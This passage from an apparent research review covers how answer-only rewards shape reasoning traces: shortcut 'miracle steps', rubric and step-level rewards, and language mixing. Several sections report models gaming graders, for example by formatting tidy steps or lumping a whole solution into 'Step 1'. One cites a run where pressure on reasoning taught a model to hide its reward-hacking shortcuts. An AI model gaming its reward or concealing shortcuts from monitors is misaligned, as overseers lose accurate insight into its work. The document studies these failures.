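Yu and colleagues then tried to raise the scores on eight tasks where both had ended near zero, including the matrix task, small sudokus and counting the ones in a binary number. They told OpenAI's o3-mini to solve these tasks and explain each step as a teacher would. Before RLVR, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions, without training it on the final answers.

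| Expert traces used | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from a plateau of about 30% without expert traces to roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. On the matrix task, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation. In a smaller test with the 1.5B model, 8 or 64 traces also raised both scores, and most of the gains remained after RLVR.

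These results suggest a different reading of the direct-answer control. Written working could help on these tasks after all, but the model rarely produced useful working by itself, so the reward had little to reinforce. This resembles the two-step example of Barzilai and colleagues, in which the model stops using the right method during training if it uses it too rarely at the start. It also fits DeepMind's early experiment, where the model's starting point seemed to affect trace error more than the kind of reward it received later.

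Imitation accounts for only part of the gain. After imitation on 2 or 8 traces, both scores kept rising during RLVR, although the reward still depended only on the answer. This may be why Fu and colleagues, who tested models after imitation without further RLVR, saw no such benefit. Some of the rise in sufficiency may reflect the style of o3-mini's traces, since a trace that copies out the starting grid is easier to follow without the question.

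### Adding the scores to the reward

The second remedy needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added one of the two scores directly to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome reward + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency)

To save computation, the researchers measured causal importance at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. A reward weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either causal importance or sufficiency raised both scores, while accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Three more runs that rewarded causal importance gave similar accuracy, but the researchers could not repeat the sufficiency runs because of the cost of calling GPT-4o-mini.

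A trace can easily score well on sufficiency by repeating the question, because the second model can then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question as well as the answer. The gains remained, so copying the question can't account for all of them. A judge also found concrete steps and explicit calculations in more of the traces, though the traces' wording became less varied.

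A model can write out more of its calculation and still get it wrong. In one sample, the model rewarded for causal importance had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote a 25-digit binary number containing eight ones, then stated that there were 16. The true binary form has 27 digits and 17 ones. The model's answer may well have depended on the sentence giving the count, which would raise causal importance, but the count didn't come from the digits the model had written.

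In another sample, the model rewarded for sufficiency had to find the fewest swaps that would make the string 11111000000 alternate between ones and zeros. It compared the string with two patterns that don't alternate, counted ten swaps for each, and concluded that the answer was −1 because the counts were equal. The correct answer is 3. The reward formula helps explain why training doesn't eliminate such traces, because it adds the extra score to wrong answers as well as right ones. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained trace gets the same reward as a correct answer with a vague one.

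### Later tests of these rewards

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by a different Yu, comes closest to a replication. The group trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, one about family and work relationships and one about filling in a number grid. They tried both of the earlier rewards and one of their own, which is given when shuffling the lines of a trace makes the answer less probable. Shuffling changes only the order of the lines, whereas cutting a trace short also removes information.

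The table gives each model's average trace length and its accuracy on five kinds of puzzle it hadn't trained on. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer. It shows how often the trace acknowledged the hint when the model followed it.

| Training | Accuracy | Trace length (tokens) | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 1,331 | 20.2% |
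| Outcome reward only | 43.6% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Plus causal importance | 35.4% | 316 | 10.7% |
| Plus sufficiency | 40.6% | Not reported | 13.3% |
| Plus shuffling score | 44.9% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

Adding a reward for causal importance cancelled the whole gain in accuracy. It also made the traces much shorter, and worse by most of the measures it was supposed to improve. A judge classed only 31% of their steps as informative, compared with 52% under outcome rewards alone. *CRoS* suggests that the model learned to exploit the cuts by putting less useful information in the trace and guessing, so that its answer would change wherever the cut fell. That explanation fits rewards that count changed answers better than it fits this one, which stays low when the model is unsure of its final answer.

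The result doesn't clearly refute the earlier work, because *CRoS* gave the extra rewards only to correct answers. It also used the untrained Gemma-3-4B as the second model that judges sufficiency, a role the original paper says needs a very strong model. The training data also mattered. When the researchers trained only on the number-grid puzzle, adding the causal-importance reward raised accuracy on the unseen puzzles from 39.2% to 43.4%. So the extra rewards can help, but they aren't reliable enough to recommend for a new model or dataset without checking the traces.

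The shuffling score uses the probabilities of the original, frozen model, so it doesn't directly measure what the model in training depends on. A trace made of independent facts could also score low even if the model needs every one of them. And the model trained with the score followed wrong hints more often than the model trained on outcomes alone (21.8% against 13.9%).

*CRoS* also measured how often a single attempt had both a correct answer and sound reasoning, using the same judge as Wen and colleagues. Training on outcomes raised this share from 15.3% to 18.8%, while accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.2%. About 43% of correct answers therefore had sound reasoning both before and after training, which is what pure reweighting would produce. With the shuffling reward, the proportion of correct answers with sound reasoning was about the same (19.4% out of 45.8%, or 42%). These figures pool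 all the problems, so a shift towards harder problems among the correct answers could be hiding an improvement.

A second attempt to reward dependence on the trace also failed. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, found that such a reward did not increase even the dependence it targeted. The paper's explanation is that a model can come to depend on having some reasoning text without depending on what the text says. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length would help detect this, but Yu and colleagues did not include that control when they cut traces. *Why2Speak* also repeated its accuracy-only training with three random seeds, and the results differed more between those runs than between rewards. Small changes on individual ReasoningGym tasks could therefore be noise, though the large differences between starting with and without expert traces are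 less likely to be.

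## Shortcut steps, and training runs that also reward the steps

A reward for causal importance or sufficiency doesn't depend on whether each step is correct. Other researchers have tried to reward sound reasoning directly, usually after documenting how often models trained on final-answer rewards reach correct answers through unsound steps.

In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues gave 146 competition problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and had maths graduate students grade the reasoning. The models answered 117 of the problems correctly, but the graders found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers (49.6%). None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. In some solutions, the model spotted a pattern in a few examples and guessed the rest. Guo and colleagues did not grade the same models before reinforcement learning,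 so we can't tell from their figures whether training on answers made such guesses more or less common.

### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked more closely at how a model gets from bad steps to a right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on final answers and read its solutions. One problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, that satisfy this equation for every n:

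f^[g(n)+1](n) + g^[f(n)](n) + g(n+1) = f(n+1) + 1

Here f^[k](n) means applying f to n k times, so f^[2](n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n with g(n) = 1.

The model first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, which fails at n = 1, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, which also fails. Next it writes that it will try a different approach and substitutes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without giving a reason for the choice. Mang and colleagues call this a miracle step, a correct result that appears abruptly without a valid derivation.

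The rest of the solution is no better. The model checks the pair only at n = 1 and says it works for every n. To show that there are no other solutions, it sets g(n) = 1 and gets f^[2](n) + 1 = f(n+1). It then misreads f^[2](n) as n squared. Under that reading, its own pair fails for n greater than 1, because n² + 1 is not equal to n + 1, but the model still concludes that the pair is the only solution. An outcome reward gives this written solution full marks because it checks only the final answer.

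To classify such solutions, four annotators examined the model's work on 170 problems from four benchmarks, with four solutions to each. They found six kinds of false positive:

| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancelling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
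| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the problem needs | 18 |
| Harmless slip | Getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some shortcuts are much more serious than others. Many teachers would forgive the most common one, skipping a check that would have passed, so the rate of false positives depends heavily on how strict the grader is. A miracle step is harder to excuse because it omits the part of the argument that should produce the answer.

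Larger models take shortcuts too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which the small model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never through sound reasoning. They gave each problem once to four leading models of 2025 and had people grade the solutions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. A shortcut was known to work on each of these problems, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems. The graders also found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they were hard to assess.

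### Did the model remember the answer?

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could sometimes produce the answer without deriving it. To test this, they had it answer without written working and used beam search to collect its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had written a miracle step and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

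Mang and colleagues consider several explanations. The problems were probably too hard to solve without working, since even with working the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt. Blind guessing would do much worse, because 64 different random guesses would include the answer to a given AIME problem only about 6% of the time. If the model used a rule of thumb to narrow the range, they would expect a much lower hit rate on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions, but the rate was similar. They conclude that memorisation probably contributed. The model may have seen some questions with their answers in pretraining, and may recall the answers but not the derivations.

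However, one of the paper's examples looks more like informed guessing. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates include 1012, 506, 1518, 675 and 404, which are close to a half, a quarter, three quarters, a third and a fifth of 2024. The correct answer is close to two fifths, so a model that tries simple fractions of 2024 would find it without having seen the problem. Similarly, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 are so simple that a student might well try them as a third guess.

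Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between miracle steps and memorisation. Whatever makes an answer easy to produce without working through the problem could also make it easy to insert into a failing derivation. A more direct test would change the numbers in a problem so that the remembered answer became wrong, then count how often the model still jumped to it.

The effect of training depends less on where the shortcut comes from than on how often it works. The theory section described a model that recalls answers more reliably than it derives them. Rewarding final answers pushes such a model away from derivation. The probe makes that example more plausible, because the model can often reach the answer without deriving it. But it doesn't show that training had this effect, since Mang and colleagues did not count miracle steps in the untrained model.

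### A marking scheme as the reward

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric. They gave it an example rubric for a proof that four points form a square, with one point for stating a strategy, six for calculating and checking the necessary properties, and three for linking those properties to the conclusion. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and describe things a marker can observe, such as a correctly written distance formula. It also had to require explicit links between steps, which a miracle step lacks.

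A second four-billion-parameter model, trained to reproduce the scores that Gemini gave with these rubrics, marked solutions during training. This grader was useful but far from perfect. Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those it scored 0 were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those it scored 10.

The main experiment trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same set of about 9,000 problems for 200 steps with PPO. One copy received the usual outcome reward, and the other received the rubric score. Gemini then checked the reasoning behind correct answers. "Verified Pass@K" in the table, like Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also sound.

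| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Harmless slips | 67 | 118 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so with 1,024 attempts the outcome-trained model solved about 8 of them (26.7%) with sound reasoning, and the rubric-trained model about 19. These results compare two kinds of training, so they don't show that rewarding answers damaged the model's reasoning. The untrained model might have scored even lower. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with a larger model, training on answers raised the equivalent score on the same exam.

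Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless slips to longer and more complete solutions, which offer more chances to make a small mistake. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where it started. The outcome-trained model undid only two rounds, because it counted each of the three operations as a whole round. It still got the right answer, because any even number of rounds returns the point to its starting position. The rubric-trained model proved that two rounds cancel out and derived the answer from that, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in a final check. Both solutions count as false positives, but the second contains a complete argument.

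### How much did the rubrics improve?

The reported drop in miracle steps, from 175 to 50, is probably too large. Mang and colleagues left out flawed solutions to which Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because a rubric reward can't fix a flaw it doesn't detect. But the rubric-trained model had learned to score well on rubrics, so its remaining flawed solutions were more likely to receive full marks and be excluded from the count.

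Their check of Gemini against human graders shows a smaller improvement. Among the correct-answer solutions that people graded, 251 of 403 from the outcome-trained model were sound (62%), compared with 304 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (67%). That difference could be noise. The two models had almost the same number of flawed solutions, 152 and 153. These figures pool all the problems, which may put the more accurate model at a disadvantage. Even so, the rubric-trained model's clearest advantage in this sample is that it produced more correct answers, though the flaws in the reasoning behind them may also have been milder.

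The same check mostly supports using Gemini as a judge. Gemini caught 97% of the solutions that people considered flawed, and it was about equally accurate on both models' work. But it also rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound, or one in six, so the verified scores are probably too low for both models.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubrics. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied some of the example solutions for training the grader and scored all of them, so its own mathematical ability could account for part of the gain. Mang and colleagues recognise this problem. To separate the rubrics' effect from Gemini's ability, they would have needed a run in which Gemini scored solutions without rubrics, which they estimate would take 200 calls per problem instead of one. A ten-point score can also favour the best attempt in a group where every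 answer is wrong, which is an advantage unrelated to soundness.

### A separate reward for each step

Mang and colleagues' rubric still scored the whole solution, so a false line in a good solution shared the credit earned by the lines around it. Xie and colleagues, whose count of wrong steps appeared at the start, measured how often a single reward per solution gives steps the wrong credit. They took 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from the DAPO training set, split them into steps and had a judge model assess each step. The table covers the 997 solutions in their breakdown.

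| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Correct | Some wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong | All right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | Some wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step. Training on final-answer rewards would reward the 18.2% of steps in correct-answer solutions that were wrong, and penalise the 49.9% of steps in wrong-answer solutions that were right.

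The judge assessed each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones were correct. If a six-step solution goes wrong at step two and then calculates correctly from the wrong number, steps three to six all count as right. Discouraging those steps does less harm than discouraging a correct opening, but the second figure counts both in the same way.

To give each step its own reward, Xie and colleagues also used rubrics, which GPT-5 wrote after comparing correct and flawed solutions to each problem. A rubric lists steps that a good solution should contain, common mistakes and, sometimes, a bonus for an elegant idea. A judge model decides which items apply to a solution and assigns each to a numbered step. The advantage of every token in step k is then

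A = (r − mean) / standard deviation + (d − mean for step k) / standard deviation for step k

The first term is GRPO's usual advantage, where r combines the outcome reward with a small reward for following the required format. In the second term, d is the total rubric score for step k, and the averages cover step k in the other rollouts.

In one of their training problems, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric has three items for good steps, worth a total of 0.8 points, and deducts 1 point for omitting the 2 from the expansion.

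Suppose that four rollouts all do the expansion in step two. Three get it right and score about 0.27 for the step. The fourth loses the 2 and scores −1, but still writes 10 at the end. Suppose also that only one of the other three reaches the right answer, so that the outcome part of the advantage is +1 for the two correct rollouts and −1 for the two wrong ones. The step-two advantages are:

| Expansion in step two | Final answer | Outcome part | Rubric part | Total |
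|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| Wrong | Correct | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 |

Training now discourages the false expansion even though the answer was correct, which an outcome reward alone can't do. A correct expansion in a failed rollout still gets a negative advantage, but a smaller one.

The method depends on same-numbered steps doing the same job in each rollout. If one rollout expands the product in step two and another does so in step three, the algorithm compares steps that do different jobs. People also disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's assignments of rubric items to steps.

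### What the separate rewards changed

Xie and colleagues compared this method mainly with an earlier one, Rubrics as Rewards, that adds the rubric items into one score for the whole response. On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a correct answer and no wrong step was 34.5% (10 of 29) under whole-response scores and 46.7% (14 of 30) under step scores. This is weak evidence because there were so few attempts. Part of the difference also comes from the step-scored model getting more answers right. All 14 of its correct answers had sound steps, as did 10 of the other model's 12 and all 4 from the model before training.

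The accuracy results are stronger. The eight-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% on six maths benchmarks after training on outcomes alone with DAPO, 69.0% with whole-response rubrics and 72.5% with step scores. The analysis of individual steps leaves out the model trained on outcomes alone, so it doesn't measure how much adding step scores to an outcome reward makes the steps sounder.

Training with whole-response rubrics also made the model correct itself more often. It used an average of 25.4 phrases of self-correction per response, compared with 0.9 before training and 14.8 with step scores. When counting the ways to seat eight people in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody had two neighbours, it corrected itself 63 times, kept restarting the calculation and ran out of space before giving an answer. Xie and colleagues argue that this happens because visible effort raises the rubric score,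 and a single score for the response rewards all of it. With separate scores, the model has less to gain by returning to a finished step.

However, the proportion of responses with any kind of loop fell from 56.8% before training to 48.1% with whole-response rubrics and 26.5% with step scores. The paper's definition of a loop also includes repeated headings and duplicated paragraphs, which probably account for most of the loops before training. So whole-response rubrics seem to have encouraged self-correction in particular, not looping in general. The outcome reward might also have caused some of the increase in self-correction, since it can make checking more common by itself.

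Models can exploit step scores too. When Xie and colleagues stopped comparing each step with the same step in other rollouts, the model put its entire solution under the heading "Step 1". That step then received all the rubric points, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

### Training against a flawed grader

If the step score replaces the outcome reward, the model has more to gain from fooling the grader. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested this in *VeriGate* with a process reward model, which scores each step without a rubric. They multiplied the step scores and used the product as the only reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for a matched model trained with the outcome reward.

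On a set of hard problems, the scores from the process reward model rose quickly during training while accuracy stayed near zero. Models trained with other rewards barely improved on these problems either, so the low accuracy is weaker evidence than the scores from a second process reward model that was not used in training. The first process reward model gave the trained model's solutions an average score of 0.51, and the second gave them 0.03. The trained model had apparently learned to produce features that raised the first model's scores, such as a tidy sequence of numbered steps, without reasoning better. The damage was much smaller with a seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.0% on GSM8K with step scores and 92.3% with outcome rewards.

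Agrawal and colleagues' solution is to use step scores only when every rollout in a group gets the wrong answer, and the usual outcome reward otherwise. With this rule, the small model's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 72.1%, and the second scorer's rating of its solutions to the hard problems rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

The rule protects accuracy but does not directly address false positives. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, a solution that reaches the right answer through a miracle step still gets the same advantage as a proper derivation. Mang and colleagues' rubrics and Xie and colleagues' step scores can distinguish the two, but only because they let the grader influence training on problems the model already solves. A trainer therefore has to either rely on a fallible grader for those problems or leave unsound solutions with correct answers uncorrected.

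### From final answers to proofs

The DeepSeek team avoided learned graders when it trained R1, partly because models exploit them, but ten months later it used them for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many theorems have no final answer to check. They report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often judged flawed proofs to be valid.

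Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the score experts would give it. Experts had scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to the experts' score, so it could invent faults in a bad proof and still be rewarded for the right score. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. After they added the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

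The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also has to assess its own proof, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A rigorous proof earns 1 if the model correctly judges it rigorous. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model identifies its real faults and 0 if the model calls it perfect. The model's best strategy is therefore to find and repair faults before finishing. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the team ran many checks on each new proof and used the confirmed faults to retrain the verifier. In the last two rounds, this process entirely replaced human labelling.

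The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The results also required a lot of computation at test time. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

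DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a learned grader of reasoning can work at large scale if its developers keep checking and retraining it. Shao and colleagues did not train a matched model with answer rewards, so the paper doesn't show how much better the proofs are than that model's would have been.

Their verifier marks the proof that the model submits, which need not contain all its working. Putting training pressure on the working itself carries a further risk. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report about a small training run that did this. Terms related to reward hacking (earning the reward by a shortcut) became 61% less common, while the share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run without this pressure,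 the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them.

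## Language mixing in reasoning traces

The DeepSeek team put much milder pressure on the reasoning of its R1 model by rewarding it for writing in one language. The traces of its predecessor, R1-Zero, had been hard to read. They sometimes mixed English and Chinese, perhaps because most of the model's pretraining data was in those two languages. R1-Zero also gave only the final answer after its reasoning, so readers had no tidy explanation to read instead.

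### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two remedies. The first was to train the model to imitate example traces before reinforcement learning. The team sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of a few thousand problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite these traces, instructing it to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. People supplied samples of the desired conversational style and checked the rewritten traces.

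The examples changed the model's voice as well as its language. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because users find such reasoning more engaging. The team warns that this voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should, since it mostly reflects the team's design choices.

The second remedy was a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

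A trace with 180 of its 200 words in the target language gets a language reward of 0.9, which the team added directly to the rest of the reward. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so losing 0.1 can have a large effect even though it is small next to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a problem are correct and equally well formatted, but 15 get 1.0 for language and one gets 0.9. The one with 0.9 receives an advantage of −3.9, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in a group written entirely in the target language.

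To measure this reward's effect on accuracy, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. The language stayed stable with the reward, but without it the traces drifted steadily away from the target language, even though the model had already been trained to imitate the example traces. Accuracy with the reward was about the same on maths and slightly lower on programming.

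The scores of R1 itself are harder to interpret. R1 started again from R1-Zero's base model and went through several stages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| R1 after imitating example traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| R1 after RL with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 65.9% |

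The team blames the low maths scores in the second row on the small number of examples. R1 never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad, but the two models differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the language reward.

### Why rewarding answers can change the language

The theory section implies that mixing should spread during training if mixed traces reach the correct answer more often than others. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for such a difference by giving English maths problems to versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its RLVR training.

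| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score if mixed | Average score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | None left |

The percentages are the share of responses with any language mixing, however little, so the model at step 1,800 may still have written mostly in English. If the score is the share of correct answers, the first row implies an expected advantage of about +0.25 for mixed responses and −0.08 for the others. These advantages would make mixing more common during training, and it did become more common.

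The later rows fit this explanation less well. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each row is based on only 64 responses. At step 1,200, the roughly nine single-language responses scored higher than the mixed ones, yet mixing later reached 100%. The published comparison also seems to be with the average of all responses at that step, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem.

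Li and colleagues also compared finished models on Chinese and English versions of MATH-500. On the Chinese problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 14.8% of its responses and the instruction-tuned version in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with RLVR, did so in 77.4%. On the English problems, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in only 0.6% of its responses, so nearly all the mixing was English inside Chinese reasoning.

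The 77.4% figure overstates how much mixing a reader would notice. A Chinese response counts as mixed if it contains a single English heading such as "Final Answer", and only 4.3% of the model's tokens were in the other language. The same test found mixing in 10.9% of R1-Zero's responses and 27.1% of R1's, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would suggest, although R1-Zero wrote more of its text in the other language (0.82% of tokens, against 0.38%). Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method, which always picks the most probable token, may explain the discrepancy. They also call their claim about RLVR preliminary, because the models they compared differ in other ways.

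A language can become more common in reasoning traces during training without helping the model reason. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, using a model they had fine-tuned to have two habits. Each question carried a label, A or B, unrelated to its content. In one habit, the model reasoned in English, answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. In the other, it reasoned in Chinese, answered B questions and refused A questions.

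The researchers then trained the model on B questions with a reward for correct answers only. It came to reason in Chinese on every B question, although the reward did not take language into account. It also usually reasoned in Chinese on A questions, and so usually refused them. The set-up is artificial, because the researchers tied Chinese to success. Still, the result shows that a rise in mixing during training is not enough by itself to support Li and colleagues' suggestion that mixing is a useful strategy, since the language may just accompany whatever does help.

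### From the reader's language to English

Training on final-answer rewards can also switch a trace entirely into another language. Huang, Ding and colleagues (*Beyond English-Centric Training*, 2025) translated a set of training problems and used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on the English, Chinese or German version. The table gives each copy's accuracy on a translated maths benchmark, with the share of responses written in the question's language in brackets.

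| Training language | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1% (99.4%) | 38.9% (91.4%) | 16.3% (94.5%) |
| English | 62.7% (99.9%) | 53.7% (89.0%) | 50.9% (96.2%) |
| Chinese | 63.3% (99.8%) | 61.3% (0.0%) | 61.2% (0.0%) |
| German | 62.8% (99.7%) | 61.4% (4.8%) | 60.7% (0.0%) |

The models trained in Chinese or German never kept to that language in their reasoning, and switching away from it seems to have helped their accuracy. All three trained models did about equally well on English questions. On Chinese and German questions, the English-trained model, which still mostly reasoned in the question's language, was 8 to 10 points less accurate than the other two. English training probably didn't change which language the model reasoned in because, for English questions, reasoning in the question's language already meant using the model's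 best language.

Huang and colleagues then rewarded the German-trained model for reasoning in the question's language. It now reasoned in German on 99.9% of German questions, but its average accuracy over six languages fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, still far above the untrained model's 30.9%. Instructing a model to keep to one language reduced accuracy by a similar amount when it worked. The instruction brought the Chinese-trained model back to Chinese on 99.6% of Chinese questions, and its average accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.7%. Given the same instruction, the German-trained model still never reasoned in German, and its accuracy hardly changed.

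One of their examples shows that the more legible trace can be the one with the mistake. A question in German asks for a maths club's profit from a bake sale. The club sells 54 cookies at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at two dollars each and 35 brownies at one dollar each, and baking cost 15 dollars. The model rewarded only for its final answers worked in English, with an occasional German word such as "Kekse" (cookies), and correctly got 93 − 15 = 78. The model with the consistency reward worked in German, miscalculated the revenue as 91 dollars and answered 76. Someone who reads only German could follow the second trace easily but not the first.

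A change of language therefore makes a trace harder to read only for people who don't know both languages, and it doesn't make a step invalid. It is also easier to fix than a missing step, because a translator can make the trace readable without working out anything the model left out.

Newer models drift in the same way. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 base models with four and eight billion parameters to imitate English traces and a smaller number of traces in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. After this training, the smaller model wrote an average of 83% of its reasoning steps in the question's language on MMATH, a multilingual set of mostly competition maths problems.

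Reinforcement learning on correct answers alone cut the share of traces in the reader's language to 1% in the smaller model, while accuracy rose from 21% to 33%. In the larger model, the share fell from 89% to 7% and accuracy rose from 25% to 40%. This is the clearest evidence that answer rewards can shift a model's traces away from the reader's language, because it compares each model with its own starting point. However, the models had already imitated ten English traces for every one in another language, so they probably reasoned best in English.

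*Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by Park and colleagues that, within a few hundred updates, GRPO amplified the language imbalances from pretraining. None of these experiments covers the leading models of 2026, which are much larger.

### Harder problems, more mixing

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied when fully trained models mix languages. They used a program to identify the language of each line in a trace, then calculated the entropy of the distribution of languages across the lines. Entropy is 0 when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread more evenly over more languages.

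The first test used logic puzzles in six languages. The puzzles had two to eight characters, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Across 12 models, entropy mostly rose with the number of characters. It also mostly rose with difficulty on multiple-choice maths questions in 15 languages. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's outputs, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary maths to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level.

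Maths and science questions also led to more mixing than humanities questions, though they seemed no harder, judging by the models' accuracy. Part of the difference may be measurement error, since a program can easily misidentify the language of a line that is mostly symbols.

The models mostly kept to the question's language when it was English or Chinese. When it was Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, they often brought in English, Chinese or both. Their final answers were more often in the question's language, so a user who saw only the answer might not notice. (A line-by-line count can also miss a single English term in a Chinese sentence, which the method of Li and colleagues picks up.)

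A reader may be unable to follow a trace even when its entropy is low. A response written entirely in English to a German question has an entropy of 0, the same as one written entirely in German. Entropy would therefore not reflect most of the change that Huang and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched slightly more often per token in longer traces. They describe four kinds of switch:

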